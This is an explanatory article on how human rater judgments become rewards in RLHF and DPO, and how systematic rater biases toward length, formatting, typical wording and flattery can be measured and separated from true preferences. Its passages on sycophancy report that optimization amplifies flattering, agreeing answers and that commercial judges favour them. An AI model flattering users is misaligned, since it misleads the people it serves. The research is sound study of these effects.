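# Separating True Preferences from Systematic Rater Bias in Reward Learning

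## How rater judgments become a reward, and what subtracting a bias means

Reward learning methods infer what an AI system should aim for from human judgments of its behavior. Engineers use them when nobody can write the goal as a formula. Helpfulness is one such goal, but most people can pick the more helpful of two answers. The people who make these judgments are called raters, and the training of most chatbots depends on them at some stage.

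Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* lists several rater biases that commonly end up in trained models: preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting, a good opening line, and answers that agree with the rater. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds possible biases from psychology, including risk aversion and myopia, which is giving too much weight to the near future. One response is to avoid collecting judgments where such biases are extreme. The other is to model the bias explicitly and use that model to infer, from what raters chose, what they would have chosen without it.

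### From comparisons to scores

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Some interfaces use a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. The mark is only relative, so, as Lambert points out, the chosen response can be wrong if the other one was worse.

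A reward model turns these marks into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for any prompt and response. Fitting it requires some assumption about how scores produce votes, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0, A wins 50% of the time; with a gap of 0.4, about 60%; and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. With many votes on the same pair and a model flexible enough to fit them, the fitted gap is the log-odds of the observed vote share.

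The formula belongs to a wider class, random utility models, in which a rater perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. How often raters disagree therefore lets us estimate the gap between two scores. If every rater always chose the higher-scoring response, the votes would show only the order. Some versions multiply the gap by κ, the choice consistency, which measures how reliably a rater picks the higher-scoring response. The plain formula sets κ to 1.

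Predicted votes depend only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those scores changes no predicted vote, so the votes can't determine the overall level. This particular ambiguity is harmless because the level doesn't affect the final language model either.

### From scores to a trained language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure, RLHF, in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to raters' comparisons, and then optimize the language model against the reward model. In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. RLHF is now one of several training stages. In another, developers train models on problems with checkable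 answers, and a program rather than a rater supplies the reward.

The optimization has a brake. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the old one, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of moving. The brake is there because a reward model is accurate only for responses that resemble the ones raters saw. It also stops the language model from collapsing onto a handful of favorite answers.

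This problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put it to good use. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x. The best possible model is then

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by exp(reward/β). The proof is short. Divide the objective by β, and it becomes a constant minus the KL divergence between the model being trained and the distribution on the right-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best the model can do is match that distribution.

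Z(x) cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so optimization multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. Since β is often small, even small gaps can change the odds a lot. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by 148.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the solution to express the reward as β × log(π*/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both responses answer the same prompt, which leaves a formula for the votes that contains only the language model and its starting point. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, as an ordinary classification problem, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert reports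 that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in controlled comparisons, though DPO remains popular because it is much simpler.

DPO's reward is implicit in the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the old model's. Skipping the separate reward model therefore does nothing to prevent a rater's habits from affecting the reward.

### Why more votes do not help

Suppose a shorter answer is better than a longer one by 0.4 log-odds. Raters who judged on quality alone would pick the shorter answer 60% of the time. But the actual raters also favor length, which adds 0.9 to the log-odds of the longer answer. The longer answer therefore leads by 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and wins 62% of the votes.

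Collecting more votes does not change this. The observed share will typically land within five points or so of 62% with a hundred votes, and within about half a point with ten thousand. The estimate becomes more precise but stays on the wrong side of 50%. The reward model fits the vote share, so it scores the longer answer 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, optimization then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(5), or about 148. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, then of the two, the ideal optimized model writes the longer one 99.3% of the time. If the raters had judged on quality alone, optimization would instead have multiplied the odds of the shorter answer by about 55.

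Random errors, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, are as likely to help one answer as the other, so over many votes they don't favor either. Even stable differences between raters do limited damage if they balance. Say half the raters favor length by 0.9 and the other half favor brevity by 0.9. The longer answer wins 62% of the votes in the first group and 21% in the second, or 42% overall, so the shorter answer wins, as it should. The fitted gap is still somewhat distorted, at 0.33 rather than 0.4, because the curve relating scores to votes isn't straight. The harm in the original example comes from the shared bias, which is the average tendency of all raters, rather than from each rater's deviation from that average.

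The same holds when raters grade responses one at a time. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) models a rating as the true reward plus a bias, and notes that nobody can recover the true reward exactly if the bias has an unknown, nonzero average.

Small shared biases matter too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters who are strained by their working conditions and might therefore favor emotionally validating answers. If a fifth of the labels come from such raters, and strain shifts their choices by 15 percentage points, the overall vote shifts by 3 points. For an evenly matched pair, that moves the vote from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 0.1, this gap is still enough to more than triple the odds of the favored answer. The numbers are illustrative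 and the effect is a hypothesis, but the arithmetic holds for any shared tendency of that size. They also calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters would, which makes the bias harder to measure without changing its size.

A real model chooses among a vast number of responses, not two, so a bias toward a trait need not make that trait more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimization makes a trait more frequent on a given prompt if and only if having the trait is positively correlated with exp(reward/β) among the starting model's responses. Here β is the KL coefficient, whereas the paper uses β for its inverse. When optimization is gentle, the condition reduces to whether responses with the trait have a higher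 average reward than those without it. Even if raters favor length, the model may not drift toward long answers if they are bad enough in other respects. There is also little to amplify if the starting model almost always or almost never shows the trait.

Actual training only approximates the closed-form solution, but the amplification does appear in practice. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, built a dataset in which simulated raters favored answers signed with names from particular demographic groups, by about 1.0 log-odds on average. After ordinary DPO, a model that had initially signed evenly across groups put a probability of 0.96 on the favored signature.

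### Three ways to write a bias down

The correction methods all start from the same piece of bookkeeping:

observed reward = target reward + rater bias

The observed reward is the score that best predicts the votes. The target reward is the score a response would get from the preference one means to serve. Rater bias is a regular tendency that someone has decided not to count as part of that preference. In the example, the longer answer's observed lead of 0.5 is the sum of a target difference of −0.4 and a bias of 0.9. Subtracting the bias puts the shorter answer ahead by 0.4. The subtraction is easy once the bias is known, but estimating the bias requires a model of how it works. Such models commonly take one of three forms.

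One way to model the bias is to add a term for a feature of the response, such as its length. The bias is then a coefficient times the number of words, and it is the same for every rater. This form comes from discrete-choice statistics. In Access Magazine, Daniel McFadden recalls using psychologists' work on choice to model how people travel. In his model, the probability of choosing each option depends on attributes such as its cost. Before San Francisco's new rail system opened, his team predicted that it would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden wanted the coefficients in order to predict behavior, whereas bias correction estimates the same sort of coefficients and then discards the one for the biasing feature.

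Another approach adds a term for the rater, which educational measurement developed to deal with harsh and lenient examiners. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, set the log-odds of receiving one grade rather than the grade below it equal to the examinee's ability minus the difficulty of the task, the severity of the judge, and a term for the step between the two grades. They applied this model to 287 candidates for a laboratory certificate, graded by 15 judges. One candidate with a raw score of 25 came out marginally ahead of another with 33 because of the judges each had drawn. Uniform severity cancels in a pairwise comparison because it affects both responses equally. The rater term must therefore depend on something that differs between the responses, and Ferrara and colleagues do this by giving each rater their own coefficient on a chosen feature.

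The last form puts a faulty planner between reward and behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses "planner" to mean the rule that turns a person's reward into what they do, errors included. The form comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from observed actions. Work in that field usually assumed that people choose optimally apart from random noise. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected that human errors are systematic. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that treats the lapses as noise will conclude that this person simply likes smoking.

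A planner can distort rewards in ways that a fixed term for a feature or a rater cannot. For example, a rater might divide any benefit by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Advice worth 10 in four days would then feel like 2 and lose to advice worth 3 today. The bias is −8, but it would be −16 for advice worth 20 with the same delay. Because the bias depends on the target reward, subtracting a constant can't remove it. Correcting it requires modeling the discounting and inverting it.

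All three forms raise the same two questions. The first is whether the target and the bias can be told apart. A vote share of 62% is equally consistent with a target of −0.4 and a bias of 0.9, a target of 0.5 and no bias, or a target of 1.0 lowered by a bias against long answers. More votes on this pair would not distinguish between these explanations, though other kinds of evidence might.

Subtracting a bias requires someone to decide which part of the raters' judgment is the bias. Raters may have preferred the longer answer because it covered a case that the shorter one left out, and they may have been right to want that. McFadden's travelers cared about cost, and nobody treated that as a bias to correct.

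## Measuring a suspected rater tendency

A developer may suspect that raters favor some feature of responses, such as length, bullet points or hedging, and want to know how strongly. The vote share on a single pair can't show this, but researchers have three main ways to isolate the feature. They can fit a statistical model to many votes and estimate its effect. They can compare only responses that are equally good by some separate measure. Or they can rewrite a response so that only the feature changes, and ask for a new judgment. All three methods depend on an assumption about everything else that might have affected the vote.

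### Regressing votes on the feature

Regression is the cheapest option because it reuses existing votes. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = quality gap + b × (feature of A − feature of B)

The coefficient b is the estimated tendency. On public leaderboards, the quality gap is usually the difference in overall rating between the two language models that wrote the responses. *MedArena* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to clinicians' votes, with terms for the number of characters, headers, list items and bold passages, and for whether a response has citations. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a similar regression on 15,000 helpfulness comparisons. One language model helped propose 24 features, and another judged which response in each pair showed each feature. The regression initially assumed that every feature was equally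 likely to help or hurt, then updated the estimates using the votes.

Reading b as a bias assumes that nothing else raters care about goes along with the feature, which is often false. For example, a model that covers every part of a question will tend to write longer answers and use headings. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) ran into this problem with votes from a French leaderboard. Correcting for style lowered models' ratings almost exactly in line with how heavily they formatted their answers (a correlation of −0.98). The correction may have removed a bias, but it may also have removed a real sign of quality if stronger models organize their answers better, and one can't tell from the votes how much of each it removed. Giving every model its own quality term accounts for stable differences between models, but the same model may also format more when it has more to say.

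The instructions to raters seldom help. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many annotation protocols leave the criteria for a good response open, especially when the raters are experts, and rely on the reward model to learn them from the votes. Raters then have no instruction on whether clear headings should count.

### Matching on quality: typicality bias

Matching is meant to hold quality fixed by comparing responses that score the same on a separate measure of it. If raters still favor the response with the feature, differences in measured quality can't explain the preference. The method relies on the measure capturing everything raters may legitimately value.

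Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used matching to look for typicality bias, a preference for conventional and predictable text. Psychology gives some reason to expect one. People tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to judge statements that are easy to process as truer. To measure typicality, the study used base models, which are language models trained to predict text and not yet trained to be assistants. A base model gives a high probability to text that resembles what people usually write. The study then modeled the reward as

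r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α × log π₀(y|x)

where r_true is the true usefulness of response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the base model's probability of writing it. If α is positive, raters reward typical wording over and above its usefulness.

Estimating α requires a stand-in for r_true. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from HelpSteer (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built with about 200 raters. The raters scored each response separately from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each prompt had up to four responses, so Zhang and colleagues could pick out 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They then used the difference in average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) to predict which response in each pair had the higher helpfulness score.

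Raters clearly gave higher helpfulness scores to more typical text. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving a response from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical raised its chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. A regression on all 28,283 pairs that also included the difference in correctness gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

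### From typical wording to repetitive output

Zhang and colleagues connect this preference to mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to give nearly the same answer every time. Putting the new reward into the exact solution for the optimized model gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp((r_true(x,y) + α log π₀(y|x))/β)

Since exp((α/β) × log π₀) is just π₀ raised to the power α/β, this becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

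This assumes that optimization starts from the base model. When α is zero, the exponent is 1 and equally useful responses keep their original proportions. When α is positive, the exponent is larger than 1, so likely responses gain probability and unlikely ones lose it, even when they are equally useful.

The exponent can be large because β is typically small, between 0.01 and 0.1 according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). Suppose a base model tells one coffee joke 20% of the time and eight others 10% of the time each, and all nine are equally funny. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. After training, the first joke goes from twice as likely as each of the others to 2^6.7, or about 104, times as likely, so the model tells it 93% of the time. Real models can be even more repetitive. In one of the study's examples, a model asked five times for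 a joke about cars told the same one about a fork in the road every time.

However, the 6.7 mixes two units. The regression estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is that average multiplied by the number of tokens. If all responses are T tokens long, the exponent should be 1 + α/(βT). For 20-token jokes, that is about 1.29, and the favorite's share rises from 20% to only 23%. At β = 0.01 it would rise to 64%. The measured bias therefore produces much less collapse among near-equals than the formula suggests, unless the KL penalty is weak or the responses are very short. The bias can still matter considerably between responses that differ widely in style. One standard deviation of typicality in the matched pairs corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35, which multiplies the odds by 33 at β = 0.1.

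It is also unclear how much of α is bias. In HelpSteer, correctness means including all the pertinent facts without errors, while coherence means consistency and clarity of expression. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a reader has good reason to prefer the clearer one. Familiar wording may be easier to read. Wang and colleagues used a base model's perplexity, exp(−average log-probability per token), as an automatic measure of coherence. Zhang and colleagues use the same quantity on a different scale to measure typicality, but they treat a preference for typical text as rater bias.

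HelpSteer also has coherence scores, so one could match the pairs on coherence as well as correctness. But that might remove some of the bias being measured, because raters may call a text coherent partly because it feels familiar. The correctness scores have the same problem. If familiar wording makes claims seem truer, a typical response may be less correct than a rival with the same correctness score, and α would understate the bias. Without an outside check on correctness and clarity, α could overstate or understate the bias.

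Zhang and colleagues also looked at four other preference datasets, with 2,500 pairs from each. Five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because those pairs weren't matched on quality and GPT-4 had labeled one of the datasets.

Typicality bias in raters may make output more repetitive, but much of the repetition has other causes. In the study's own test on poems, a diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then to 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came before the model had trained on any preference comparisons. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, also measured losses at both stages in the Olmo 3 models. The version trained to reason step by step lost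 62% of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning and another 4% during DPO. The version that answers directly lost 38% and then 23%, and its DPO data included pairs judged by a GPT model rather than by people.

*Verbalized Sampling* addresses the collapse by changing the prompt. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. The method doesn't change the reward and would be useful whatever had caused the collapse, so its success is weak evidence about how biased the raters were.

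### Rewriting the response

Rewriting changes the feature directly, so it doesn't need a separate measure of quality. But the rewrite must change nothing else, and language models, which usually do the rewriting, are bad at changing only one feature.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) built a test case from film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to make each one begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos without being asked. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. They corrected for this by rewriting the review a second time, so that it began with a vowel again, and comparing the two rewrites. Both were free of typos and scored −5.6, so the apparent effect disappeared.

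This cancellation requires that the rewriter's side effects not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their influence on the reward simply add to that of the feature. On leading reward models, comparing the average rewards of long and short responses gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did.

RATE measures reward models. To measure raters, someone has to show them the rewritten pairs and collect new votes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did both, for five features:

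- length
- structure, meaning the use of lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and rewrote the result to reduce it again. Three people voted on each resulting pair, and the majority decided. Most voters were online workers in the United States and Britain, but three of the paper's authors judged the vague answers because those questions required knowledge of language research. Four reward models and three commercial language models also evaluated the same pairs.

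It is hard to change only one thing about a response, such as its length. In the paper's example, a short sentence says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol levels, so it also has more information and more jargon. A second rewrite that shortens it won't necessarily cancel these extra differences. A rater who compares the two versions is therefore judging the added information and jargon as well as the length.

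### When a reward model departs from the raters

The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Some of this conflict comes from noise in the majority vote. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one split as 67%. For length, the average was only 72%, so about one pair in six had a unanimous vote, even after the study set aside ties and three-way splits.

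The results for individual features are more informative than the average. People chose the answer lengthened with padding 34% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60% of the time. For jargon, the shares were 21% and about 48%. The reward models roughly matched people on lists and chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did. The commercial judges chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

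A reward model can learn biases that its raters don't have. Shapira and colleagues analyze a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, where any bias in the reward must come from the votes. But a real reward model has to generalize from a limited number of comparisons in which features occur together. If answers with jargon also tend to be more accurate, votes for accuracy will look a lot like votes for jargon. Jargon may also be easier for the model to detect, so the model can learn to reward it even if the raters don't prefer it.

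A weakness of the comparison is that the people who voted on the rewrites had not supplied the reward models' training data. That data came from Skywork, a collection that Zhang and colleagues describe as a hybrid. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response had jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, and when only one was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The training labels thus slightly favored jargon, while the voters clearly disfavored it. Part of the gap between the models and the voters may come from this difference in raters and responses, and only the rest from the reward models' own exaggeration.

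Either way, it is a mistake to measure one and correct the other. The bookkeeping for a trained reward model needs another term:

reward model's score = target reward + rater bias + the model's own error

Suppose raters add 0.2 log-odds for jargon and the reward model adds 0.9. Someone who measures only the raters will subtract 0.2 and leave 0.7 in place. If they measure only the reward model, they may blame the raters for all 0.9 and pay to retrain them, when most of it comes from how the model generalized.

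### Repair with added counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then used new training examples to correct the reward models. They took existing comparisons in which neither response had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and kept the same winner. Training on 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples per feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary comparisons mixed in, reduced the average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated version from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

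Nearly all of the gain in agreement came from two features:

| Feature | Change in conflict with the human majority (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

With 100 pairs per feature, the last three changes could easily be chance, but there is a plausible reason for the two increases. The reward models' preference for lists was already about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was slightly weaker, so there was no excess to remove. The counterexamples lowered both preferences anyway, because a model learns to penalize a feature that appears only in losing responses, however much people like it. The human votes on the rewritten pairs had already shown which features needed a penalty.

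## What rater votes can and cannot reveal about bias

Even an exact measurement of how strongly raters favor a feature doesn't show how much of that favor is bias. In statistical terms, the bias may not be identified, meaning that different amounts of bias could predict the same votes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies this idea to models of how people choose. A model passes the test if an unlimited supply of choices would be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behavior as the true one.

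### One bias parameter for each rater

Ferrara and colleagues work out what votes identify for a simple kind of bias. In their method, BA-DPO, the designer declares an attribute, such as a signature with a woman's name. Each response y either has the attribute, δ(y) = 1, or lacks it, δ(y) = 0. Rater k gets a single bias parameter, θₖ:

log-odds that rater k picks y over z = r(y) − r(z) + θₖ × (δ(y) − δ(z))

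Here r is the target reward. If both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the last term is zero and the vote depends on r alone. If only y has it, the rater adds θₖ in y's favor. Setting every θₖ to zero gives the Bradley-Terry model.

As in DPO, the target reward is implicit in the language model's probabilities. The bias parameters are separate from the language model, which runs without them after training. During training, they change how much the model learns from each vote. When the model does not yet prefer either response, ordinary DPO gives a vote a weight of 0.5. For a rater with a bias of 2 toward an attribute, BA-DPO gives a vote for that attribute a weight of only 0.12, because the bias already explains the vote, and a vote against it a weight of 0.88.

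### What the votes fix and what they leave open

Take one letter signed with two different names, so that the versions differ only in the attribute. Rater A picks the version with the attribute 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Rater B picks it 88% of the time, a log-odds of 2. If the attribute itself adds a to the target reward, then

a + θ_A = 1

a + θ_B = 2

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that B's bias is 1 higher than A's, whatever a is. But two equations can't fix three unknowns, and every row of this table predicts the same votes:

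| Attribute's reward (a) | Rater A's bias | Rater B's bias | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | The attribute is worthless and both raters favor it |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Rater A is unbiased |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | The raters are unbiased on average |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | Both raters undervalue the attribute |

Adding raters doesn't help separate true preferences from bias, because each rater adds another unknown. Comparing different texts doesn't help either. To see why, suppose a second set of rewards r′ and biases θ′ predicts exactly the same votes as r and θ.

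1. Take a pair in which y has the attribute and z lacks it. Both sets must give each rater the same log-odds, so r(y) − r(z) + θₖ = r′(y) − r′(z) + θ′ₖ.
2. Rearranging gives θₖ − θ′ₖ = [r′(y) − r′(z)] − [r(y) − r(z)]. The right-hand side is the same for every rater who judged this pair. Call it c. The second set lowers all of these raters' biases by c.
3. If one of them also judged another such pair with somebody new, the new rater's bias falls by c too. When chains of shared pairs link all the raters, everyone's bias falls by the same c, so the differences between raters stay the same.
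4. On every pair that differs in the attribute, the side with the attribute gains c in reward. On every other pair, the reward gap doesn't change. The second set is therefore the first set with c added to the attribute's reward and subtracted from every rater's bias.

Any value of c works, because the addition and the subtraction cancel in the formula. The votes can therefore show how each rater deviates from the average, but not the bias that all raters share. Real votes are noisy, so the model is trained to fit them as closely as possible rather than exactly. The argument still holds, because all the best-fitting solutions predict the same log-odds.

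If two groups of raters never judge the same pair, each group can have its own c, and the votes can't show which group is more biased. Assigning raters to pairs at random normally prevents this.

The choice of c strongly affects the trained model. At β = 0.1, moving one unit from the biases to the reward multiplies the odds that the model produces the version with the attribute by exp(10), about 22,000.

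The model also assumes that a rater's bias is the same on every prompt. If so, votes can show that headings are worth more in a manual than in a chat, because only the reward can vary between the two. If raters' bias toward headings also varies, a difference in votes could come from either the reward or the bias.

Modelers can set c without discussing it when they follow some statistical conventions. They often penalize large rater parameters to keep estimates stable, as *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) does in a model of clinicians' judgments about mental health care. If someone added a penalty on squared biases to BA-DPO and left the reward free to adjust, the entire shared tendency would count as preference, because training would settle on the third row of the table, where the biases (−0.5 and 0.5) have the smallest sum of squares.

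Making the rater model more flexible can add quantities that votes can't determine. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a spread as well as an average reward. Doubling every average and every spread changes no predicted vote, so pairwise votes can't determine the scale. To set it, the paper adds the probabilities that each response's value exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. But if the same raters judge whether responses exceed these thresholds, a bias they share can affect those judgments too.

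### A test with planted biases

Nobody knows the true biases of real raters, so Ferrara and colleagues used 60 simulated raters with known biases in their experiment with signatures. They took 7,177 pairs of responses from a public dataset and signed most of them with woman-coded or man-coded, and black-coded or white-coded, first names from published studies of discrimination. In about a fifth of the pairs, the same response appeared under two names. The other pairs had different texts, with or without different names. Four simulated raters voted on each pair, following the formula above. On average, the raters favored woman-coded and black-coded names by about 1.0 log-odds each, although one group of 20 leaned slightly against black-coded names.

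The results below are the probabilities each model assigned to names with the attribute. They come from the simplest version of BA-DPO, which has one bias parameter per attribute, shared by all raters.

| Model and attribute | Start | After DPO | After BA-DPO | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, woman-coded | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 89% |
| Qwen 0.5B, black-coded | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 81% |
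| Llama 8B, woman-coded | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 95% |
| Llama 8B, black-coded | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 93% |

A separate reward model scored the answers with their signatures removed, and found no loss of quality compared with DPO.

A second version, with a shared bias plus a deviation for each rater, produced almost the same language models. The language model isn't given the raters' identities, so it can't learn their individual deviations. Only the shared bias can affect it, and the votes don't identify that bias.

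The deviations describe the raters well. The estimated biases correlated with the planted ones at r = 0.95 for woman-coded names and 0.98 for black-coded names, and they predicted held-out votes about as accurately as the planted biases did, at around 75%. But adding 1 to all 60 estimates would leave the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation is not evidence that the shared level is correct. For black-coded names, the three groups had average biases of 2.62, −0.34 and 1.11, and the method estimated 1.90, −0.22 and 0.83. These estimates rank the groups correctly, but the overall level and the gaps between groups are about a quarter too small.

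The method also depends on declaring the right attributes. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the woman-coded attribute, the probability of black-coded names stayed at 0.99. The correction for woman-coded names also weakened, removing only 28% of the shift. The model had moved toward the names of black women, so the undeclared bias toward black-coded names also favored woman-coded names.

### Why the correction worked

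In the simulation, names add nothing to the target reward. If woman-coded names really were worth 1 and every rater's bias toward them were lower by 1, the theorem implies that the votes would have exactly the same probabilities. Given the same starting model, BA-DPO would then produce the same result and remove a real preference. It succeeded in the actual experiment because its anchor, the outside assumption that fixes c, happened to be true.

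That anchor is the starting model's own rate of using the attribute. Training begins with the language model unchanged and all the bias parameters at zero, and either the model or the bias parameters could absorb the raters' shared tendency. In practice, the bias parameter absorbs most of it because it learns quickly, and the language model stays close to its starting rate. In one check, Ferrara and colleagues made the small model learn four times as fast. The share of the shift that BA-DPO removed fell from 93% to 72% for woman-coded names and from 84% to 55% for black-coded names, although the estimated bias toward woman-coded names hardly changed. The split between reward and bias therefore depends partly on training settings unrelated to what raters value.

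The experiment also made the starting rate correct by design. Before training on any votes, Ferrara and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on answers they had signed with random names, so it used the names about equally. A real starting model's rate isn't guaranteed to be correct. On real raters' preferences for length, BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, but the votes can't show whether that was the right amount.

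### When nothing is known about how people err

BA-DPO leaves only one number per attribute undetermined because it assumes that biases add to the reward, stay the same across prompts and concern a declared attribute. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what behavior reveals without any assumption about how people err. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and tries to split this behavior into a reward and a planner.

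Any reward is consistent with a person's behavior, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and simply produces that behavior. An AI system that has only this evidence can't rule out a large loss by choosing cautiously. Whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half of the largest possible loss.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very simple. Applied to a rater, they are:

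- The rater wants nothing and just happens to vote this way.
- The rater wants to cast exactly these votes, and does so.
- The rater wants to avoid casting exactly these votes, and fails every time.

If a planner and reward fit the behavior, running the planner on the reward generates that behavior. The shortest program for the behavior is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the simplest such pair. Each absurd explanation needs only a program for the behavior plus a short instruction. The second, for example, gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. So all three absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

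Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the explanation we would accept is considerably more complex, because it has to describe both the person's behavior and how far each action falls short of what they want. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full explanation would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the behavior itself doesn't contain this information. Judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. Centuries of work on rationality have also failed to produce a simple rule for inferring preferences from behavior.

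Simplicity also barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite, and this result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the correct reward and have the correct planner reverse it back before acting, the behavior is the same and the program is only slightly longer.

### Replies to the argument

The conjecture is the weakest step. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, one reviewer objected that an earlier draft hadn't justified the assumption behind the conjecture, then found the reply convincing. But a critic can still object that the correct explanation, even if it is long, might be the shortest way to generate human behavior, which is complicated too. If the brain really does combine wants with flawed reasoning, the shortest program for its output might do the same. The absurd explanations would then contain the correct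 one, plus a few extra instructions.

That would put the correct explanation first, but possibly by a small margin. Under the usual weighting of programs by length, ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and another reasonable language could reverse a ten-bit difference. The conjecture remains unproven, but even if it is false, simplicity is an unreliable basis for deciding what people want.

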